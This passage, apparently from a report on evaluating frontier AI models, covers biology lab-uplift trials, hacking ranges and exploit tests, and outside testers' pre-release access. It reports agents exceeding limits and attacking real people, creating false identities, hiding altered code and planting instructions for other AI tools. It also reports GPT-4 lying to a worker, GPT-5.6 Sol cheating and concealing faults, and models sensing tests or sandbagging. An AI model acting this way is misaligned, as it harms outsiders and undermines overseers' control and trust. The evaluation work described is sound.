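People with models were about four times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2.6 to 6.9. On some of the sets they outperformed experts. But Zhang and colleagues had few participants. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 people who could program did the longer computing tasks, usually one each. Those ten people gave many answers, which are good evidence of how they performed but weaker evidence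 of how novices in general would.

In all these trials, participants only had to submit a good answer. None of the trials tested whether they could carry out what the answer described.

### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

Until 2026, published trials of hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial run by the research group Active Site. Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each.

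Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised measuring liquids, grew cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured genetic material. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. Participants had to choose materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones, and they could make as many attempts as they liked.

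The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

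| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the AI group if the models made no difference. The main measure showed no sign of a benefit, but two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI access cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

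Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%.

The evidence that AI helped is stronger for growing cells, but not conclusive. The difference was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The researchers also compared four tasks, and even if AI had no effect on any of them, chance alone could produce at least one P value below 0.05 nearly a fifth of the time. However, the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average and with fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

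Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The effect had an 85.5% probability of being positive, and the multiple had a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62. The team added this analysis after the trial because completion rates were so low, which means it deserves less weight than the main measure.

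The AI group also made more partial progress. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one, the last step of assembling DNA. A trial that recorded only final success would have missed this pattern, and someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish if given longer.

Even the few who completed the core tasks had not shown that they could make a virus independently, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and tested the stages separately. But participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and a determined person could do both.

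### Where the models gave bad advice

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people gain through practice and can't easily learn from text. This includes keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show the hand movements involved.

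Tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Assembling DNA caused far more trouble, even though part of that task is done at a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined that part with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and pick a suitable method before starting bench work. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, so the bench work looked like the main obstacle.

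Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. So only 29 people had a chance of succeeding in the lab, and 12 of them did. That is a success rate of 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

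Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong advice on this step. This fits the original trial's finding that the AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know whether the others would have failed even with the right choice. Still, their analysis shows that much of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was a lack of good advice, which better models could supply.

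They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. Both improvements should help novices most. But old transcripts can't show how participants would have acted on better advice, so a new trial is still needed to test whether uplift has increased, as the finding suggests.

### Why strong answers may not lead to laboratory success

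Novices may also fail to get all the help a model could give them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Over the eight weeks, the AI group's belief that the models were helping declined, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

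Experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may follow it for days before realizing it is wrong. This could explain why a model can beat virologists at troubleshooting but do little for a beginner, and why AI systems have helped trained researchers more than they helped these participants.

When a project has several demanding steps, both groups can have low completion rates even if the model helps at every step. Suppose a project has three steps, and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all three is 6.4%, close to the internet group's result. If a model raised the chance on each step to 50%, the chance of finishing would almost double, to 12.5%. The Active Site trial was likely to miss an effect of roughly that size.

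Laboratory trials also take so long that newer models come out before the results appear. Participants in the Active Site trial mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and the analysis of the transcripts followed in November, the month GPT-6.2 was released. Developers still rely on question sets for release decisions, despite their weaknesses, because testers can run them on a new model within days.

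### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

Hong and colleagues conclude that strong results on written tests may overstate how much models help in a physical laboratory. Some readers went further and took the trial as confirmation that the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse by novices. They also note that question sets don't test whether someone could obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join all the stages together, as a real attacker would have to.

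SecureBio's researchers think future trials could find more uplift, because newer models give better advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants used ordinary chat services, without specialised biology tools or software that automates laboratory work, and had little practice in prompting.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because someone with some laboratory training could recognise bad advice and supply the kind of hint that improved the agents' choices in LabBench. A model might therefore help that person cause harm well before it could guide a beginner. OpenAI's 2024 study found a larger average gain for experts than for students, which is consistent with this, but neither gain was statistically significant. No published trial of experts doing hands-on work is as large as Active Site's.

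The critics on both sides are partly talking about different models and users. For complete beginners using the models of mid-2025, the Active Site trial is the best evidence, and it makes a very large average benefit unlikely. It doesn't rule out a modest one, and it provides little evidence about the most capable and persistent participants, who would matter more in a real attack than the average participant. It also can't show how much models released a year later would help the same people. A new trial lasting more than eight weeks, with current models and participants who already have some laboratory skill, would address most of these doubts, but the models would have changed by the time the results arrived.

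## Hacking tests: practice networks and expert-led searches for flaws

Hacking tests produce results much sooner than laboratory trials. Testers can simulate a company's network or install a widely used browser, and they often know within a day or two whether the model has broken in. The simplest tests are self-contained puzzles. A cyber range, or practice network, is more realistic because the model has to work its way through a whole network. In the most realistic tests, experts supervise a model while it looks for unknown flaws in real software.

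### Puzzles with known answers

Besides capture-the-flag exercises, testers use puzzles, each based on an already repaired flaw in real software. The model gets the version from before the repair and has to write an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to take control. Testers can run hundreds of these puzzles and mark them automatically.

Solving a puzzle shows that the model has one of the skills needed for an attack. But the testers have already done part of the attacker's work by choosing a target that can be broken and often pointing to the flaw. A model that solves every puzzle may still fail in a network where nobody has pointed out the flaw.

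Puzzles also become too easy. By the time OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, it had retired its internal capture-the-flag exercises because models had become so good at them. One benchmark it used instead was ExploitBench, whose 41 known flaws all come from the part of a browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

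OpenAI thinks this score may be too high. The model earns full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts takes full control, and it may have read about these old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra took control far more often on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. Memory of old flaws can't explain these results. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

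A test built from fresh material can still become too easy. In SRE-Bench, models must work out what a program does without seeing its source code, and the 262 puzzles come from programs that the benchmark's makers wrote privately. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 68.7% of them at least once in four attempts, while Astra solved 99.2%, so a later model has almost no room to do better.

METR has to look for cheating in its own tests, and hacking tests have the same problem. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Some benchmarks now also check how a model succeeded. ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws, counts a success only if an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw.

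### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on *The Last Ones*, a simulation of a small company network with weak defences. AISI deliberately left a route through the network for models to find, and completing it takes a 32-step attack. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model AISI had tested.

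Completing a range shows that a model can, without human help, plan an attack, link many steps together and recover when something fails. But The Last Ones couldn't show whether a model would find a way through a network with no deliberately planted weaknesses.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, a difference that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress.

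AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The network follows many of the defensive practices that experts recommend, and AISI did not plant a route for attackers through it.

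*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, describes the institute's first use of the Zero Energy practice network. Both Astra models compromised the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company network, weak defences) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
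| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The arithmetic for unbroken failures also works for unbroken successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, so testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate in that set-up is at least 78%.

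GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve the range, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These costs cover only the use of the model. An attacker would also have to get hold of a version that would not refuse to help.

AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Still, the two Astra models worked in a way AISI had not seen before in its ranges. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

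AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the results don't precisely measure how much models improved after April. The new range may also not stay useful for long. Both Astra models succeeded every time, so they and any better model can be compared only on time and cost.

### What the conditions on Zero Energy leave open

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could get the models to do. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for hacking and restricts access to their most advanced hacking abilities.

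Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. The test therefore can't show whether a model would escape notice in a live network, where staff might spot an intruder during a 15-hour attack. This may matter because, on the short challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100% at simulated network attacks but only 52% at evasion, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

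AISI also misconfigured the range, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login details, but AISI compared their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can move through a hardened network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

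The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A small network has fewer ways in but also less to search through, so its size could have made the attack harder or easier. The models had no internet access, which may have limited their performance. AISI described the result as a lower bound.

Some news coverage compared the five hours of the fastest run with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it. A useful comparison would need skilled people to attack the same network under the same conditions.

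### Unknown flaws in real software

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench did not show whether it could find new flaws in software that professionals had worked hard to protect. To test this, OpenAI's experts had it attack real products in a laboratory, including a widely used browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system.

OpenAI's experts supervised Astra only for safety and to check its results. OpenAI did not let them suggest ideas, point the model to promising parts of the code or steer it away from dead ends, as security researchers usually do when they work with an AI agent. Astra received a goal, the source code, a working copy of the target and common research tools. It could use the web and share the work among up to 64 subordinate agents.

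After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit for the browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a prepared file.

Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system. Within 12 hours it had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI told the software's maintainers about the flaws and did not publish the products' names.

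A saturated benchmark can't provide this kind of evidence, because a score of 100% shows only that a model can solve the hardest puzzle in the set, not how much further its ability goes. Astra can't have relied on memory in the expert-led tests, since nobody had published the flaws, and OpenAI had not made the browser or the kernel breakable for the tests. Testers also need to assume less about how the results apply to a real attack, because finding and exploiting unknown flaws in protected software is very close to the ability they are worried about.

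The browser test also shows why experts need to check the result. An automatic grader that tested only whether the first exploit gained control of the machine would have accepted it, even though the exploit worked on a weaker version of the browser than the one people use.

OpenAI described these successes but gave no success rate, so there is evidence that Astra can do such work but not of how often it would succeed. The model had the source code, which an attacker might not have for every product. A real attacker would also have to get the exploit to a victim and avoid detection. Comparing models this way is difficult because maintainers fix the flaws one model finds, so the next model is tested on a different target.

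Another of OpenAI's tests, Sandbox Bench, avoids part of that problem by using flaws that were not publicly known in 21 of its 22 challenges. The challenges use software similar to components of OpenAI's internal systems. Astra solved 10, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. OpenAI could give both models the same challenges and be fairly sure that neither had seen the answers, but this works only while the flaws stay secret.

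Irregular's results on real products were less dramatic. Its FrontierCyber tests contain 226 challenges to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

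That seems to conflict with OpenAI's report of success against a hardened browser and operating system. The two organisations may have chosen different targets or used the word "hardened" differently. Their test conditions also differed. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI allowed web access and dozens of subordinate agents. Seven failures are too few to rule out the ability. Even if the seven challenges were equally hard and each counted as one attempt, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 35%.

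### When tests reached the real world

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

The incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, arose in testing. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explains that agents running the ExploitGym evaluation compromised a third party's systems. Astra was not one of the models involved. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

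OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If so, a model may be most likely to cause this kind of harm inside a testing organisation, where safeguards are often turned off.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in late July, which it disclosed on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of an existing practice network with a new one, across 122 runs of seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

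In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several false identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant instructions that other people's AI coding tools might follow.

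The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding, and that human vigilance rather than a technical barrier had stopped them.

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour they had stopped the evaluation runs and isolated the machines. AISI also disabled internal access to the most capable models. But the agents had been acting outside the task since 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring this evaluation as it ran.

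AISI had let the agents use the internet to download tools, so they had not escaped from the test environment. It also had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its limits. The mistake can't be the full explanation, because other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

The unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Those figures are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, because AISI couldn't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Estimates of a success rate usually assume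 independent runs, so internet access can undermine the measurement as well as create a danger.

It is uncertain whether newer models would do the same. OpenAI built a simulation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in AISI's own simulations in September, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model that stays within limits in one setting may not do so in another, and neither set of tests shows how a model would act on the live internet.

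### Testing without the internet

AISI had allowed internet access because skilled human attackers have it, and a test without it might underestimate what a model could do. AISI had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. After the incident, it decided to require testers to justify internet access each time. It also began adding finer controls on network traffic, monitoring during each run, and checks that a model can solve the task in the intended way.

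On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. By 10 November it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy with the internet switched off throughout. The updated ExploitGym benchmark also keeps models offline during each run.

Testing offline is somewhat less realistic. A real attacker can look up documentation, download tools and try to deceive a company's staff, but a model in a closed network can use only what testers put there. A failure may therefore show only that the model lacked a tool it would normally have downloaded. This makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy harder to interpret. The successes are much less affected, because a model that can compromise a network offline could probably do so at least as well with the internet.

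The largest loss is the chance to observe attacks that work through people. The July incident showed that an agent could invent identities and use them to pressure a stranger. Zero Energy could not have revealed this because it had no real users and no outside world. Testers can simulate websites and people, but a model may recognise the simulation. In April 2026, AISI found that an AI agent in a closed test environment could identify AISI by name and work out who one of its human operators was, despite initial countermeasures.

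OpenAI's expert-led tests instead allowed web access while specialists supervised the model. This makes the tests more realistic, but it takes many hours of expert time and would be hard to extend to a comparison as large as AISI's 122 runs. AISI's finer network controls are meant to let some traffic through without that supervision. Testers would still have to decide in advance which connections an agent needs, and in July the agents misused the connection AISI had allowed for downloading tools.

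## Reports by outside testers with early access

Developers run most tests of unreleased models themselves, and a worrying result can delay or cancel a launch. Some developers also give outside specialists early access. How much an outside report adds depends on which version the testers had, how long they had it, whether the developer acted on their findings, and who could stop them from publishing.

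### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated versions that were candidates for launch. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio had only eight days of access to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

To prevent biological misuse, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate filters, called classifiers, to catch dangerous material that the models let through. SecureBio tested variants of the same underlying model with both protections, with refusal training alone, and with neither. OpenAI does not release the variant with neither, which is called "railfree".

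The first variant with classifiers off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work. That was roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline of 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra also improved slightly on a test about human pathogens, but it scored lower on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and were not a distinct step up in biological ability.

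These scores leave out any question the model refused. That is a reasonable way to measure the model's knowledge, but it could mislead if the model refused mainly the hardest questions. The four variants on SecureBio's virology chart scored within about three points of one another, so the choice of safeguards probably made little difference to the scores.

"No distinct step" is a comparison with a model that was already very capable, so it reveals little about how dangerous either model is. It was useful to OpenAI mainly as a check on its own tests, which had also shown little change.

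### The weakness in refusals

One finding, about the model's safeguards, led to a change in the model before release. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders to avoid supplying material for a dangerous organism. One of SecureBio's benchmarks tests whether an AI agent can get around this screening. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below the railfree GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%, so the ability was not new.

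Earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this benchmark even with the classifiers off. The first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Model's own refusals | Classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First variant with classifiers off | On | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant with classifiers off | On | Off | 100% |
| Production versions (three configurations) | On | On | 100% |
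| Railfree | Off | Off | 0% |

In some cases the first variant replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio thought this reduced the direct risk, but that the help could still apply to dangerous inputs. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated variant, which refused every request without help from the classifiers.

SecureBio found the fault because it could switch off the classifiers while leaving the model's refusals on. A tester with only the production version would have missed it because the classifiers blocked every request. The railfree variant couldn't have revealed it because OpenAI had deliberately removed that variant's refusals.

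The fault matters even though the classifiers would still have protected the public. SecureBio points out that attackers may find ways past classifiers, and that OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. In either case, the model's own refusals would be the next defence. The fault also shows why testers can't assume that a new model has inherited the last one's safeguards.

The retest used the benchmark that had exposed the problem, so a perfect score shows that OpenAI corrected this behaviour, but not how well the model refuses other dangerous requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that on a broader test, which mixes harmless and high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90%.

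Outside testers found a specific weakness, OpenAI changed the model, and the testers confirmed the change, all before release. OpenAI might have caught the weakness by itself before launch.

### ARC Evals and GPT-4

ARC Evals had much more limited access in 2023. OpenAI says in its GPT-4 system card that it gave the team early access to several versions of the model, but that the team could not fine-tune them. ARC also never had access to the version that OpenAI later released. The system card doesn't state how long the tests lasted.

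ARC tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. It put GPT-4 in a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. The tasks included setting up another language model on a new server, making sensible plans, and hiring people online for small jobs.

In the best-known example, GPT-4 asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. This showed that the model could produce a useful lie in the middle of a task, but it was weak evidence about the larger threat, which would have required the model to complete many such steps.

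ARC's preliminary finding was that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But OpenAI acknowledged that the released version was better at solving problems and had a longer context, so it could work with more text at once. Weaknesses in both areas had helped hold back the earlier versions, so ARC had tested a weaker model than the public received. The team's later experiment with different versions of GPT-4 showed how much that can matter.

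OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risk. It released GPT-4 before that work was done. The exercise was valuable mostly as practice, and OpenAI was at least open about what was missing.

### METR and GPT-5

By the time the same team, now called METR, tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it had three weeks, all the key background information it asked for, and access to the model's written reasoning in some of the tests. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to copy and sustain itself without human help, or to seriously mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work. METR expected these conclusions to hold after a further improvement about as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

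OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon as about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4½ hours. METR thought this was far short of what the threats it was assessing would require. It also found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, and was confident that these failures were real, which made it less likely that the test had run out of hard problems.

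GPT-5 might still have been deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. METR had another AI model search the reasoning from 789 runs, and it found no clear evidence of this. But people who read some of the reasoning themselves found that GPT-5 sometimes considered that it might be in a test and changed its approach to suit. It once identified the exact task, though in other runs it guessed the wrong test or organisation.

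### What the assurance checklist adds

Testers cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model lacks an ability, its developer suppressed the ability, the model is hiding it, or they did a poor job of eliciting it. METR therefore asked OpenAI about matters that only the developer could know.

| What METR needed to be true | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not made the results misleading | It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning |
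| GPT-5 was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage | The measured abilities fitted the increase in training computation, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning harder to monitor |
| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | It knew of nothing that directly contradicted the main results, and of no tool or elicitation technique that would drastically improve performance |

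The first answer affects how much METR can conclude from the 789 runs. Suppose a developer had penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning mentioned deceiving someone. The model might learn to leave out such remarks and deceive people anyway, so METR could infer very little from their absence. If the developer hadn't penalised them, a model that planned to underperform would be more likely to write the plan down, and METR's failure to find one would be better evidence that there was none.

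The last answer is relevant to the elicitation gap. Outside testers can't establish in three weeks that nobody could get much better results from the model, but a company that has used it for longer may already know of a better method. If OpenAI's researchers had a tool that doubled the model's performance, METR's score would greatly understate what the model can do.

OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its results, and the reasoning behind the checklist is sound, but METR has to trust the answers. In its report on a later model, *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, METR wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and was assuming they were true. Honest answers can also be wrong, because a developer may not know how training affected its model, and "no direct pressure" doesn't rule out unintended indirect pressure.

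Even so, specific answers are worth more than a general assurance that a model is safe. If OpenAI turned out to have had a much better elicitation tool at the time, it would have made a false statement to its evaluator, a risk that developers avoid when they say nothing about their tools.

For its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR added questions about how OpenAI used the model internally. OpenAI said it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. OpenAI also shared confidential information about METR's assumption that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months. METR needed OpenAI's help to judge whether this assumption was reasonable, because testing a finished model can't show what its developer plans to build next.

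By June 2026 METR was also drawing conclusions from incidents inside OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this, because monitoring that caught these faults would probably catch more serious ones. METR added that a later model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether such a model behaved better or only hid its misbehaviour, outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a normal test before release does not provide.

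### Testing too late

METR's strongest objection to its own GPT-5 evaluation was that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed. A model that can speed up AI research or spread on its own is dangerous as soon as its developer starts using it internally, and it can also be stolen before release. METR therefore wants such assessments made before or during training, or with enough margin to cover the next stage of development.

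This matters less for the kind of risk SecureBio studies. A member of the public who wants help with a biological weapon can't use the model until it is released, so a fault that OpenAI corrects eleven days before launch harms no one outside the company.

Developers sometimes release a model before they finish fixing the weaknesses that testers found. FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5's biological safeguards. It found several partial weaknesses and a possible way past all the layers, but no way to do this without making the model's answers much worse. OpenAI said it was working on some of the weaknesses and would strengthen the system after release.

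### Who controls publication

OpenAI suggested ways for SecureBio to get the best performance from GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio published its results on 2 December, 15 days after the release. It also reviewed its own work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessment from the AI Evaluator Forum, and says it follows principles built on that standard in every assessment.

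The formal terms of METR's arrangement with OpenAI are more restrictive. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR explained that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information, not an approval of the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review, and it was free to publish any part that relied only on public information.

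But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR says the public should therefore not treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI's confidential answers make METR's measurements easier to trust, but relying on them also gives OpenAI a say over what METR can publish.

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said that such a review of the GPT-5 report removed further details and exact wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said that none of these cuts affected the conclusions, but readers can't check this. The missing wording matters because small differences in how OpenAI phrased an answer could change what it promised.

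METR can avoid the trade by working alone. METR's *Evaluation reports*, a list of its assessments, marks those on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba as having "no company involvement". The developers had no agreement with METR that would let them delay publication, but METR also couldn't use private answers about training to interpret the scores. Working alone is possible with open-weight models, which anyone can download, but not with a closed model before release.

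### Why developers limit access

Protecting trade secrets is the least disputed reason for letting developers review testers' reports. METR itself thinks it is reasonable for developers to check for technical details that could help a competitor, and developers would probably share less without that check.

Giving outside testers a model without safeguards is also a security risk, because it will help with things the public version refuses. OpenAI described extra controls to reduce the chance of someone stealing such a version of GPT-5. Developers can lower the risk of theft by running the model on their own machines and letting testers connect to it, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The tester then never holds the weights, though an intruder who took over the tester's account could still misuse the model. The July 2026 incident at AISI, in which agents under test acted against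 real people, gives developers some reason to be cautious about other organisations' security too.

Neither reason justifies very short tests. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and a longer period under the same controls would have revealed no more trade secrets. Testers also need time to notice a surprising result, ask about it and test again, as SecureBio did. A tester with little time and background information may miss a real ability, or may raise a false alarm that the developer could have cleared up with one answer.

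### The dispute over British access

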